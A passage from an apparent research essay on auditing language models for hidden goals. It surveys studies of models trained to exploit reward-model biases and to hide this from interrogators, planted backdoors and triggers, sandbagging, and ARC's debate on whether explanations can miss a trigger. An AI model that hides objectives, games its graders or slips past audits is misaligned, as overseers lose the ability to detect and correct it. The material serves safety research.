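The count doesn't apply to the stored cue, because the cue relies on abilities stored elsewhere in the model. Ten bits, the size of a single row in the table, are enough to select one of 1,024 objectives, which the model can then pursue using its general ability to plan. That ability presumably depends on macrofeatures, but an auditor would expect to find it in any capable model. Gaperon's French trigger works similarly, with a memorized phrase setting off the model's ordinary language abilities. A cue that is always active should at least affect the activations on ordinary prompts. If the cue is active only after a trigger, as in *Sleeper Agents*, the auditor sees the ability to plan but no sign of the bad objective.

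Memorized facts escape detection for a different reason. The motive is general, and an auditor might well find it, but it can be as bland as "give answers that score well". The model's behavior depends on its facts about what scores well, and each of those can be an arbitrary entry. Adding another fact changes the behavior without changing the motive or the planner.

In a comment on Google DeepMind's 2023 study, alignment researcher Lawrence Chan agreed that even very large networks do some pure memorization. He gave the example of canary strings, which are unique strings that people add to test data so they can tell later whether a model trained on it. Models can often recite these strings, and no macrofeature could help them do so. But Chan hoped that no interesting cognition depends mainly on unreadable memorization of this kind. In that case, we might never understand how a model builds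 up the facts behind a dangerous capability, or even know what all of them are, but we could still recognize the circuits that use them.

The hope looks sound for the table of actions, because the table can't support competent behavior in new situations. For the cue, the hope may be correct but still not help much. All the interesting cognition is in the planner, which an auditor can recognize, but safety depends on which goal the planner pursues, and the entry determines that. With memorized facts, much depends on how suspicious the motive looks once someone has found it. The best-known experiment on hidden objectives is a case of memorized facts.

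### A model that learned about its graders

Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second model that scores answers in place of human graders. Reward models have biases that a language model can learn to exploit. In March 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, for which they trained a model to exploit such biases and hide that it was doing so.

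In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the procedure on the open model Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. They first trained it on the original study's synthetic documents, which describe 52 invented biases. According to these documents, reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate, even where it doesn't belong, and Python code with unidiomatically styled variable names, and they mark down health advice that tells the user to see a doctor.

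Next, the team taught the model to act on the biases. They sampled several answers to each prompt, instructing the model to maximize the reward model's score for some of them, and counted how many biases each answer exploited. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train the model to prefer the two highest-scoring answers to the two lowest. The original study had used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate chosen answers, followed by reinforcement learning. Both teams held out five biases, and the replication team removed every example that its classifiers flagged as one where any of the five applied.

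In the last stage, an automated interrogator tried to extract confessions, and the team trained the model to prefer answers that revealed nothing. One of the 52 biases gave the model a reason to do this, since the documents claim that reward models severely penalize any admission that flaws in training affect a model's behavior. Before this stage, the model would explain its odd habits when questioned, and even cite the fictional Oxford study from the documents. Afterwards it almost never explained them, even when the interrogator already knew the secret.

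Both models also came to exploit the held-out biases, which their training data described but which they were never rewarded for exploiting. A stored list of rewarded behaviors would not produce this. The models seem to have learned a general goal, something like doing what reward models score highly, and applied it to facts they had memorized.

Two details of the replication make this reading less certain. When Sheshadri and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning instead of DPO, the model exploited the held-out biases less than it had after reading the documents alone. They suspect their filter missed some examples in which a held-out bias applied and the answer ignored it, so the model learned to ignore it too. But the drop also means that the documents alone had already produced some of the behavior, and each set of documents may have taught the model a separate habit.

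The team also showed the model news articles, one of which described a preference the model had never read about, such as a liking for bullet points. A model with a general motive should adopt the preference more readily when the article attributes it to a reward model than when it attributes it to, say, a mathematician. The Llama model showed only a small difference, with largely overlapping confidence intervals. In a version based on Anthropic's Haiku model, the difference grew by 11 percentage points over training. So the evidence for a general motive is reasonable in Haiku and rather weak in Llama.

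Sheshadri and colleagues also looked for the motive inside the model, using a sparse autoencoder that other researchers had trained on the original Llama. They examined the 20 features that were most active at the start of the model's answers. One was also active on the synthetic documents and wherever the model exploited a bias, whether by giving a country's population in brackets, using needless decimals, recommending a movie or urging the user to vote. Separate habits wouldn't need a common feature, so this is some evidence for a macrofeature behind them. In the original Llama, though, the same feature is active mainly on chemistry and other technical text. An auditor who relied on that usual meaning would probably have overlooked the feature, and the team isn't sure that finding it would have revealed the objective.

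### What the auditing teams needed

Anthropic gave the original model to four teams without telling them what was wrong with it, and three identified the objective. *The Looming Threat of AI Misalignment and Hidden Objectives*, a summary from the United Nations University, reports that the fourth team could only query the model and had no access to its training data or internal workings.

The losing team could neither use interpretability tools nor search the training data, so its loss doesn't show that interpretability made the difference. Sparse autoencoders did help, because some features led auditors to synthetic documents that semantic search, which looks through the training data by meaning, had failed to find. But UNU adds that in other cases semantic search turned up much the same information. That's what one would expect if the objective relies on memorized facts. Even if those facts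 are unreadable in the weights, an auditor who can search the training documents can read them in plain English without knowing how the MLP layers store them. Google DeepMind's team had similarly proposed tracing answers back to training examples.

Four teams are too few to rank the tools, and nobody can play the game twice. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent that can play repeatedly. A single agent found the objective in 13 percent of attempts and tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42 percent. Interpretability tools and semantic search were key to finding the objective. Anthropic developed the agent on this same game, so these figures may somewhat overstate its ability.

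Later work suggests that an auditor can recover some of the facts without the training data. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before and after fine-tuning, and lists the tokens that rise most. On the Llama replication, this produced tokens related to at least a third of the 52 biases. The list depended on the text used. With Spanish text, it included words for colors, which match a held-out bias about color words in Spanish answers. "AI" was also among the top tokens, a clue to the theme all the biases share. But the method requires a copy of the model from before the suspicious training, which is a hard requirement to meet if the goal could have arisen at any stage.

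### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviors

Testing audits on one hidden objective can't show which audits work in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, ranging from constant flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Half the models learned their behavior from documents describing it and half from sample conversations in which an assistant displayed it. The team then trained all of them to avoid confessing, using a milder method for some and a stronger one for others. An AI investigator questioned each model and submitted ten guesses, and the team counted the audit as a success if any guess was right.

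With only a chat interface, the investigator succeeded 35.5 percent of the time. The most useful tools had another model write a wide variety of prompts. One of these, which made the target continue raw text outside the chat format, raised the rate to 58 percent. Tools that read or change activations helped less. On document-trained models with the milder concealment, they raised the average from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. With the stronger concealment, the investigator did slightly worse with them than with chat alone.

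Internal tools could still help a good deal in individual cases. One model was skeptical of AI regulation only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. The investigator identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features for AI governance and criticism of government. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, which are models trained to describe another model's activations in words, and in 15 with each of two prompting tools.

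The investigator also missed evidence it already had. When it examined a model that cheats at impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the test cases, the autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

The investigator's success depended heavily on how a model had learned its behavior. Averaged over all tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3 percent of the time on document-trained models with the milder concealment, and 22.2 percent on conversation-trained models with the stronger one. Possibly, documents teach a model statements about itself that the right prompt can elicit, while conversations teach it a way of behaving and perhaps no such statements. If so, the objective in Anthropic's game, which the model learned from documents, was one of the easier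 kinds to find.

Some audits may fail to find a behavior because the test model doesn't have it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened thirteen of the smaller AuditBench models for this problem before using them. To pass, a model had to show its supposed behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to provoke it, and clearly more often than the original model, which hadn't been trained to show it.

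The UK's AI Security Institute also had mixed results with tools that examine a model's internals. In its auditing game on sandbagging, where models deliberately underperform on tests, no single method fully solved the problem. Linear probes and sparse autoencoders were useful but could be fragile and easily confounded.

### A general rule can be hard to read too

Pursuing a goal competently requires general rules, as the count of table entries showed. Auditors have so far had trouble reading even small general rules, so this finding is not yet reassuring.

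In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 copies of a small model, Gemma 2 2B, to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. In one scenario, the model decides whether to violate a safety policy, given ten fields such as the level of oversight and whether logging is on. Each rule is a decision tree that tests one to four of these fields. A tree that tests four fields has only 15 branching points but gives an answer for every possible input, so it is very unlike a lookup table. The models followed their rules on more than 95 percent of new examples.

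An AI auditor saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others. In some runs it also received the output of one interpretability tool. The team trained a third of the models to explain their decisions truthfully, a third to give a confident but false explanation, and a third without any explanations. This design guards against a common mistake. If asking the model would have revealed the rule anyway, a tool that seems to find it hasn't added anything. In mathematical terms, the most that a tool can improve the best achievable accuracy is

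gain ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

where Y is the model's decision on a new input X, W is the tool's output, D is the set of ten examples and V is the model's explanation. The term I measures how much W still reveals about Y once the auditor knows everything else. When a truthful explanation already settles Y, it falls to zero.

| What the auditor gets besides ten decisions | Accuracy, no explanations trained | Accuracy, truthful explanations | Accuracy, false explanations |
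|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Only gradients and relevance patching, a related method, helped reliably. Both estimate how strongly each field pushes the decision toward yes or no. Their advantage was larger on the easier question of which fields the rule uses. But with rules that test four fields, every method was right only about 57 to 61 percent of the time.

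Zhong and colleagues then tested how well each tool's scores tracked whether a field belonged to the rule. Membership in the rule explained about 56 percent of the variation in relevance patching's scores, but less than 3 percent for the autoencoder-based scores and another common readout of activations. The scores from those last two methods mostly reflected which fields were in the prompt, or varied for reasons unrelated to the rule. This is a problem for Chan's hope because, even if the important cognition uses readable features, an auditor can read what a model represents and still not know which parts of it drive the decision.

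### Looking for what other models lack

Another approach is to compare the suspect model with several others, on the theory that a planted goal should be unusual. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, trained one large dictionary of features on four models together. To audit a fifth, they fit a linear map D from the shared features z to the new model's activations h. They then compute the remainder

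r = h − Dz

and train a small sparse autoencoder on r alone. Whatever the five models have in common should mostly end up in Dz, and anything peculiar to the new model should remain in r.

Researchers planted three objectives in each of two models, Mistral and Qwen: promoting a made-up dessert brand, arguing for Ptolemy's epicycles, and mentioning the Flying Spaghetti Monster in answers. In all six paired runs, the feature for the planted objective ranked first in the remainder. On Mistral, the best matching feature ranked twelfth in an ordinary sparse autoencoder and ninth in a dictionary shared between just two models. Suppressing the top features during generation cut the planted behavior from 100 percent of test prompts to zero.

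This result looks better than any in AuditBench or Pando, but the task was easier. Wu and Che trained each small autoencoder on transcripts in which the model displayed its objective, then ranked the features by how much more active they were on those transcripts than on matched control prompts. An auditor who didn't already suspect that the objective involved a dessert brand wouldn't have those transcripts.

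Wu and Che acknowledge that the comparison also misses a bad tendency if every model in the panel has it, because the tendency then counts as normal and ends up in Dz. This could matter a lot for naturally acquired goals, since models that are trained similarly may well pick up similar goals.

One reported finding involved features that nobody had planted. Compared with the panel, Qwen had an unusual group of features about emergency powers, media suspensions and public order. Suppressing these features lowered the share of answers with a law-and-order framing from 100 to 42 percent on a set of social issues. This finding can't be checked against a known right answer, and the same features might have looked ordinary if the panel had included more closely related models.

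### Are planted goals easier to find than natural ones?

Nearly all the results so far concern goals that researchers planted by fine-tuning a finished model on a narrow set of texts. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) give a reason to distrust these results. They ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 random web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They then translated these averages into words. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "culinary". Adding the difference back into the activations made the model write about baking even when the prompt asked for something else.

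An AI auditor given this readout and five questions identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91 percent of 33 test models. With the readout and no questions, it identified the subject for 82 percent. Without the readout, it identified the subject for 39 percent using 50 questions.

Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training text is about baking, the model can reduce its errors by always leaning toward baking, and it then does this even on unrelated text. As evidence, they found that removing the difference made all three models they tested worse on the fine-tuning texts and two of them better on ordinary text. Mixing unrelated text into the training weakened the trace. When half of the training texts were unrelated, the auditor's average grade was too low to conclude that it had identified the subject, although some models also learned the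 false facts less well. The broad training that turns a raw model into a chat assistant left little or no trace.

A well-hidden association should have no effect until its key appears, so a constant lean toward a subject is nearly the opposite. Some of the success in finding planted goals may therefore come from a side effect of how researchers plant them. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that this side effect may make the AuditBench models easier to audit than models whose bad behavior emerges more diffusely.

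But planted behaviors don't always leave this trace. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to have demographic biases when answering medical questions, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients. When they ran much the same test on models trained without any unrelated data mixed in, every training method scored at least 0.989, where 1 means no readable trace. One possible reason is that a quarter of the training examples left out the patient characteristic and taught the model to answer normally, so training did not reward leaning toward the bias all the time.

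Wang and colleagues also found evidence that careless training can make a planted behavior harder to find. The Pando models had lost some of their general ability, scoring about 86 percent as high as the original model on a test of chat quality. When the team retrained 80 of them with DPO, they recovered most of this loss. The logit lens, a tool that converts a model's intermediate activations into words, improved most on the models that recovered most. This is only a correlation, but damage to the models could explain some of the poor results for internal tools in Pando. So we can't assume that auditors would do worse on a natural goal than on a planted one.

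In the medical models, the auditor's success depended heavily on which bias it was looking for. Bias about race was the easiest to detect and bias about age the hardest. The auditor did best where the model's written reasoning mentioned the patient characteristic, even though the team had trained the model only on final answers. In those cases the model's output revealed the bias, which presumably wouldn't happen with a well-concealed goal.

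Audits of commercial models have so far had their clearest success with behavior that the model doesn't try to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's auditing procedure on three models trained to sabotage the company but not to hide the sabotage. A human working with an automated agent identified all three and didn't flag either of two harmless models.

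If a hidden goal arose on its own during ordinary training, an auditor would lose several of the aids that worked in these experiments. There might be no set of synthetic documents to search for, because the relevant facts could be scattered through the whole training corpus. There might also be no clean earlier version of the model to compare with if the goal developed gradually. The motive would still have to generalize, so it should still depend on macrofeatures, but the experiments provide little evidence of how often an auditor would recognize them.

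## Whether an explanation of a model may accept misbehaviour as a brute fact

When auditors look for hidden goals in a model, a person or an AI agent has to read the evidence they gather and work out what is wrong. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment, hopes to make this step unnecessary. It wants a computer to build a mathematical explanation of a model during training, then use it to calculate how often the model will do something catastrophic.

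An explanation of a model could include memorized associations that no person could read. But it would have to accept many of them as brute facts, regularities it takes as given and doesn't derive from anything simpler. If it may accept as a brute fact that "Obama" follows "Barack", it isn't obvious why it may not also accept that the model behaves well when asked, and a deceptive model could then go undetected.

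### Explanations for a computer to use

A proof about a network has to allow for every way its parts could interact, including those irrelevant to the behavior in question. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) therefore dismisses proofs about large networks as unworkable and proposes heuristic explanations instead. These treat things as unrelated until someone points out a connection. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but 1/10 is the best estimate if the digits behave like random ones. Unlike a proof, this estimate may change if someone finds a pattern in the digits.

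ARC also wants its estimates to be "mechanistic", which roughly means that they are derived from the structure of the computation, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an extreme example. Suppose a rough analysis suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of 100 test inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. If there are 2ⁿ possible inputs and nothing in the explanation accounts for the 1s, a mechanistic estimate is only 100/2ⁿ. Sampling would give the wrong answer for a model that behaves well only when tested, which is a reason to avoid relying on it even though the mechanistic estimate looks perverse here.

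### Counting surprise

To compare explanations, ARC uses surprise accounting. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads carries one bit. The score of an explanation is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

The first term counts the free choices in the explanation, which are the points where something could have been otherwise but happened to work out. The second measures how unlikely the behavior remains given the explanation. An explanation is better when the sum of the two terms is lower.

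ARC's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. The inputs feed a top half and a bottom half, and a final OR gate combines their outputs. The circuit looks random, yet it outputs TRUE for all 2⁸ = 256 combinations of inputs.

| Explanation | Its own surprise | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | 256 bits | 256 bits |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 bit | 106.25 bits | 107.25 bits |
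| Also, the NOT gates follow a pattern | 16 bits | 91.17 bits | 107.17 bits |
| Also, each AND is matched by an OR | 23 bits | 0 bits | 23 bits |

Without an explanation, each of the 256 results is as unpredictable as a coin flip and carries one bit. Specifying that the last gate is an OR rather than an AND takes one bit. An OR gate gives TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so each result then carries only log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits.

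The NOT gates in the two halves also correspond. Checking this takes 15 comparisons and shows that the halves have a slight tendency to disagree, which raises the chance of TRUE to 0.78125. This improvement barely justifies the extra comparisons. But another seven comparisons show that wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. The bottom half is therefore the exact negation of the top half, so one of them must be TRUE, which fully explains the output.

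An auditor also needs to know when to stop looking. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) counts a network as fully understood when the total surprise is no larger than the bits of optimization used to select it. That optimization can't exceed the number of bits in the network's weights. For a network with 10 parameters that finds the smaller of two numbers, ARC reached about 40 bits: 14 from checking the signs and rough sizes of the weights, 4 from comparing coefficients, and 22 from confirming two near-equalities. This gave an error rate of about 1 in 13,000 without any sampling, and ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the optimization involved. ARC has not done this for a network with 432 parameters that finds the second-largest of ten numbers.

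### What a random table costs

Suppose the behavior is a table of K keys, each assigned one of V values at random. With no explanation, the surprise is K log₂ V bits. An explanation that lists every entry removes all of that surprise but takes K log₂ V bits to store, so the total of surprise and explanation length stays the same.

No cleverer explanation can do much better for most tables, because there are far fewer short descriptions than possible tables. Under any fixed way of writing explanations, at most a fraction 2⁻ᶜ of the possible tables can have a total that is c or more bits below K log₂ V. A saving of 20 bits is therefore possible for at most about one table in a million. A random table can happen to be regular, for example by having the same value in every row, but almost none are.

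For Google DeepMind's 1,500 athletes and three sports, the formula would give 1,500 × log₂ 3, or about 2,377 bits, if the sports were random and equally common. The true figure would be somewhat lower because names are partly informative about the sport. ARC accepts that if no explanation has a lower total than the lookup table, the table is a good enough explanation. This agrees with Google DeepMind's argument that pure memorization leaves no useful macrofeatures to find.

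### Matolcsi's objection

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, later published a critique of its plans. His biggest worry was about brute facts.

When GPT-2 reads "Barack", it continues with "Obama". The full reason includes the 2008 election and the events that led to it, which are not inside the network, so an explanation of the network has to accept the link as a brute fact, a regularity of the training data. A model that behaves well in every test when the prompt asks it to also shows a regularity, but accepting that one as brute would defeat the purpose of explaining the model. The model might behave well because it has a goal of gaining power and predicts that pretending will help. An explanation useful for safety would have to break the good behavior down into that goal and that prediction.

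When Matolcsi left, ARC planned to use a scoring function that rated how important each thing was to explain, rather than draw a sharp line between the two cases. An automated search would explain the most important and easiest things first, until it had used a set percentage of the compute that went into training the model. Matolcsi calls this the problem of capacity allocation, and he doubts that anyone can write such a scoring function.

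His example is a model that knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory connecting them. By most measures, an explanation that derived both from gravity would be better. But a search rewarded for such explanations might use up its resources rediscovering Newton's physics, which the model never learned, before reaching anything to do with deception. So the search should explain only what the model itself understands. Matolcsi isn't sure that this requirement means anything, especially for the tiny networks ARC was studying at the time.

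Explanations that appeal to goals raise a similar difficulty. You can expect food on a store's shelves because competent people have the job of putting it there, without knowing how they do it. Some explanations of an AI's behavior will need steps like this. But suppose an AI guards a diamond, and the whole explanation of its behavior is that it is competent and wants the cameras to show a diamond. That explanation fits an AI that tampers with the cameras as well as it fits one that protects the diamond.

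### The replies of 2025

One commenter answered that ordinary training already solves the same problem. A model doesn't have enough parameters to memorize separately that apples fall, that pears fall and so on, so it has to compress these facts into something more general, while it simply memorizes "Obama". This choice results from reducing the model's errors, and nobody has to specify it. A well-designed search for explanations could make the same choices and accept as given only what training had accepted as given. It would not accept deliberate deception as given, because a model that deceives on purpose has derived that behavior from something else.

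Matolcsi was not convinced. He found it unsurprising that training sorts facts in this way, since it favors simple models that fit the data. But that doesn't necessarily get rid of scheming. The search for explanations would have to uncover scheming even where doing so neither improved the model's performance nor made the explanation simpler, yet ignore the countless other details that don't matter for performance. He saw no way to build that preference into the search.

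A researcher at ARC suggested that a working theory of heuristic explanations would be valuable even before anyone had settled the question of brute facts. Matolcsi replied that no one could apply the theory to a diverse range of networks without settling it. After talking to others, the researcher agreed that the question was unavoidable in any realistic use, because any model worth worrying about learns from real-world data. The researcher still expected the question to become easier once there was a precise notion of explanation.

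### ARC's position in 2026

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) conceded that part of the worry in Matolcsi's critique had been justified. In 2025, ARC had imagined treating some logical facts as inexplicable, such as the chess rule of thumb that a queen is worth nine pawns. Christiano wrote that if this could be a brute fact, it was hard to see why "the model tells the truth" could not be one too.

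ARC has since given up that idea. It now holds that everything purely computational needs an explanation, and it accepts brute facts only about data from an unknown source. The rules of chess and the weights of a chess program fully determine how losing the queen affects its chances against a given opponent. ARC therefore wants to calculate that effect more accurately than one could by playing out games with the same computing power. But someone has to measure how often people ask a chatbot for homework help, because calculation alone can't reveal it.

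Michael Winer's 2026 overview of ARC's research gives a reason for treating the model and the world so differently. Training has heavily optimized a model's parameters to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, but nothing has optimized the world this way. So it should be safe to learn about the world from samples, as long as the analysis of the model is mechanistic.

ARC prefers the simplest facts about the data that are enough to explain the model. That "Obama" follows "Barack" is a simple fact, and a tiny part of the model's parameters represents it. "This model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, because stating it requires a description of the model. It could be a fact about the data if someone had removed every example on which the model misbehaved, but Christiano argues that no reasonable learning method would adopt such a convoluted hypothesis.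 He also argues that a misaligned model must be doing interesting internal work, such as planning and inference, and that its behaviour follows from this work rather than being a brute fact.

Matolcsi thanked him for the update and said he was no longer close enough to the research to engage with it.

ARC has also become more definite about how long an explanation may be. In ARC's early post *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, the simplest hope was that explanations would be shorter than models. This can fail in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The rules take perhaps 200 bits to write down, but a regularity in the game's behavior may depend on one particular pattern of 250 cells. The 2025 statement of the goal instead allows an explanation to be as long as a constant times the model's number of parameters. For a model with a trillion parameters,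 Christiano hopes for a single explanation of roughly the same size that is good enough to answer typical questions about the model. A very specific question that takes n bits to state might need another n bits of advice.

This is supposed to remove the problem of capacity allocation, because the explanation has to cover all the structure the model has learned, so nobody has to choose which parts get capacity. The explanation leaves out unstructured details, which the computer works out when required. For example, suppose a circuit has 100 inputs but its output depends on only ten of them, and by chance it outputs 1 for 49 percent of the 1,024 combinations of those ten. The explanation would state which inputs matter but not the 49 percent, which the computer would find by trying the combinations.

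ARC has made progress on the computational half of the plan. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average outputs of networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. For the same amount of computation, their error was in some cases over 100 times smaller than sampling's, and the advantage was greater for rarer events. But these networks had random weights and had never learned a fact, so the results don't test ARC's treatment of brute facts. Christiano acknowledges that this treatment hasn't been ARC's main focus and that testing it has to wait until ARC can explain trained networks in purely computational settings.

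### Can simplicity draw the line?

Simplicity does seem to exclude the claim that worried Matolcsi, "this model is always nice". Even at one bit per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes 8 billion bits to describe, and the claim would take about as many.

A backdoor entry takes far fewer bits to specify. Choosing one word from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits. Linking "Barack" to "Obama" takes two such choices, or about 31 bits. A trigger of three arbitrary words takes 47 bits, and picking its payload from 1,024 behaviors the model already has takes another 10. The total of 57 bits is less than twice that of the ordinary fact, and many harmless facts must take more. Any complexity limit loose enough to allow a language model's factual knowledge would therefore also allow this backdoor.

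The distinction between model and data also doesn't help if the backdoor came from the data. In Gaperon's training text, French followed a certain Latin phrase, a regularity as simple as many facts about presidents. Winer's argument that nobody has optimized the world to fool us fails here, because someone has optimized that part of it. He makes an exception for data poisoning in a footnote.

For ARC's purposes, however, accepting an entry as a brute fact is different from overlooking it. An explanation built on the assumption that "the model is always nice" leaves out any misbehavior. If the assumption is instead that "after these three words, the model misbehaves", the explanation includes the misbehavior, and a computer can use it to estimate how often harm will occur without anyone having to find the entry or understand why it's there. Christiano says that ARC's system would never report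 that a model is trying to take over, but that when a model was trying to, the estimated chance of an investigator finding something horribly wrong would jump. The same should apply to a trigger, provided the explanation includes it.

The greater danger is that the explanation leaves the entry out. Suppose that without the entry, the explanation gives the triggered behavior a 1 in 1,000 chance. Under surprise accounting, including the entry adds 57 bits but removes about 10 bits of surprise each time the trigger and payload appear in the data, so it lowers the total from the sixth appearance on. There would thus be good reason to include the entry in an explanation built while the model trains on poisoned documents, but not in one built afterwards from clean data, where it would add 57 bits and remove no surprise.

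ARC's formal goal doesn't force the entry in either. With the computing time of 1/ε² runs of the model, an estimate must have a squared error of at most

ε² × Var(M)

where Var(M) is the variance of the model's output M over random inputs. This is the error one would expect from averaging 1/ε² samples. (The full version averages over many randomly chosen questions, so that an explanation can't simply contain the answer.) Let M be 1 when the model misbehaves and 0 otherwise, and let the trigger appear in a share p of inputs. The variance is p(1 − p). An estimator that ignores the trigger and always answers zero has a squared error of p², which meets the standard as long as 1/ε² is at most (1 − p)/p, or roughly 1/p. For three specific words in a fixed position, with every word equally likely, 1/p is 50,000³. The estimator could ignore the trigger until it had time for about 125 trillion runs,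 enough to try nearly every combination.

This standard is only a minimum. ARC expects to do much better than sampling on trained networks, which have a lot of structure, and also plans to search for kinds of input that make catastrophe more likely. But one arbitrary entry offers little structure to exploit. Winer's overview uses a measure called sophistication, which counts only the bits needed to describe the kind of thing an object is and treats the rest as noise. A random table scores very low, because "it's random" covers everything important about it. That seems right for a table of capitals, but if one of the rows is a trigger, the measure treats the part that matters for safety as noise.

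ARC's remedy is to build the explanation while the model trains, adding each fact as the model learns it, including facts that people don't know. ARC thinks this is necessary because most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing more than running it would. If they are right, an explanation built during training could contain a trigger that nobody could extract from the finished weights. An auditor who receives only the finished model would not have that explanation.

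## Hazardous knowledge made of ordinary facts

If an auditor could read every entry in a model's table, a planted trigger would look odd, whether it was a line linking three Latin words to sabotage or a cue such as "favor the company". Hazardous technical knowledge might not stand out. It can consist of true, published facts that each belong in a textbook, and the danger may lie only in having enough of them together. An auditor could read the whole list without noticing the hazard, even if nobody had tried to disguise it.

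### Seven dangerous sets out of 1,024

Suppose a harmful procedure draws on ten public facts. It always requires facts 1 to 6, and its last step requires either facts 7 and 8 or facts 9 and 10. Of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of these facts, only 4 + 4 − 1 = 7 are enough for the procedure. Four contain facts 1 to 8, four contain facts 1 to 6 with 9 and 10, and the subtraction is needed because the full set of ten belongs to both groups. The smallest sufficient sets have eight facts, so a reviewer who checks the facts one at a time, or even in all 45 pairs, finds nothing wrong.

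A real reviewer wouldn't know which ten facts to look at. If a model has stored 1,000 facts about a subject, those facts can be combined into 499,500 pairs, about 166 million triples and about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ sets of eight.

An expert who already knows the procedure has less work to do than these numbers suggest, because the expert only has to check the two smallest dangerous sets. The numbers apply to an auditor looking for hazards that nobody has described yet, as enumerative safety would require. The structure also helps a developer make the model safe. Removing any one of facts 1 to 6 breaks all seven sets, provided the model can't work out the missing fact, so the developer needn't identify the combination, but removing fact 7 leaves the other route open.

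Having the facts also differs from being able to use them. Choosing the relevant facts, putting steps in order and noticing mistakes are skills that apply to many subjects, so they should depend on macrofeatures. A conclusion that the model can derive from other facts isn't a memorized association either, because a rule available to the model predicts it. Even a perfect list of stored entries would leave out that conclusion, but a user could still get it by asking.

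### Inferring a fact that no document contains

Withholding a fact from a model's training text may not be enough, because the model might infer it from the rest of the text. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are far weaker than current models. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between known cities and cities identified only by made-up names such as "City 50337". The made-up names stood for Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. Every known city in the data was at least 2,000 km from the hidden one, so that no nearby city would reveal the answer.

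After fine-tuning on about 5,000 statements about each place, the model named the right city 56 percent of the time on average, without written reasoning. It also gave 57 percent probability to the right local food when the alternatives came from neighboring countries. When the researchers instead put up to 200 of the statements in the prompt, GPT-3.5 essentially failed. They infer that the fine-tuned models probably worked out the city during training rather than piecing it together from remembered distances when asked.

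If so, training turned thousands of harmless statements into a stored link that no document contained. This would weaken Google DeepMind's suggestion to trace answers back to training examples. An auditor who traced "City 50337 is Paris" would find many statements about distances, none of which mentions Paris.

The ability was unreliable. GPT-3.5 could write definitions for most of a set of simple arithmetic functions after training only on individual input-output pairs, but it did poorly when the data came from a mixture of two unnamed functions. GPT-4 did better on all four tasks where the researchers compared the two models. The researchers thought models of the time were unlikely to make such inferences in settings that matter for safety, where the inferences would be more complex. Ordinary training text would also scatter the evidence among irrelevant documents, although the variety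 of that text might make the inference easier.

Later work has often looked at what models infer about their own behavior. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes models that learned to always take the risky option and could then report that they were risky. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) says that training a model to give 19th-century bird names made it act as if it were living in that century in other contexts too. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) notes that models absorb claims from reliable sources more readily than claims from unreliable ones when other training data confirms what the reliable sources say. These results show that models infer patterns that were never stated explicitly, but none shows a model reconstructing a censored technical fact.

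### Leaving the facts out

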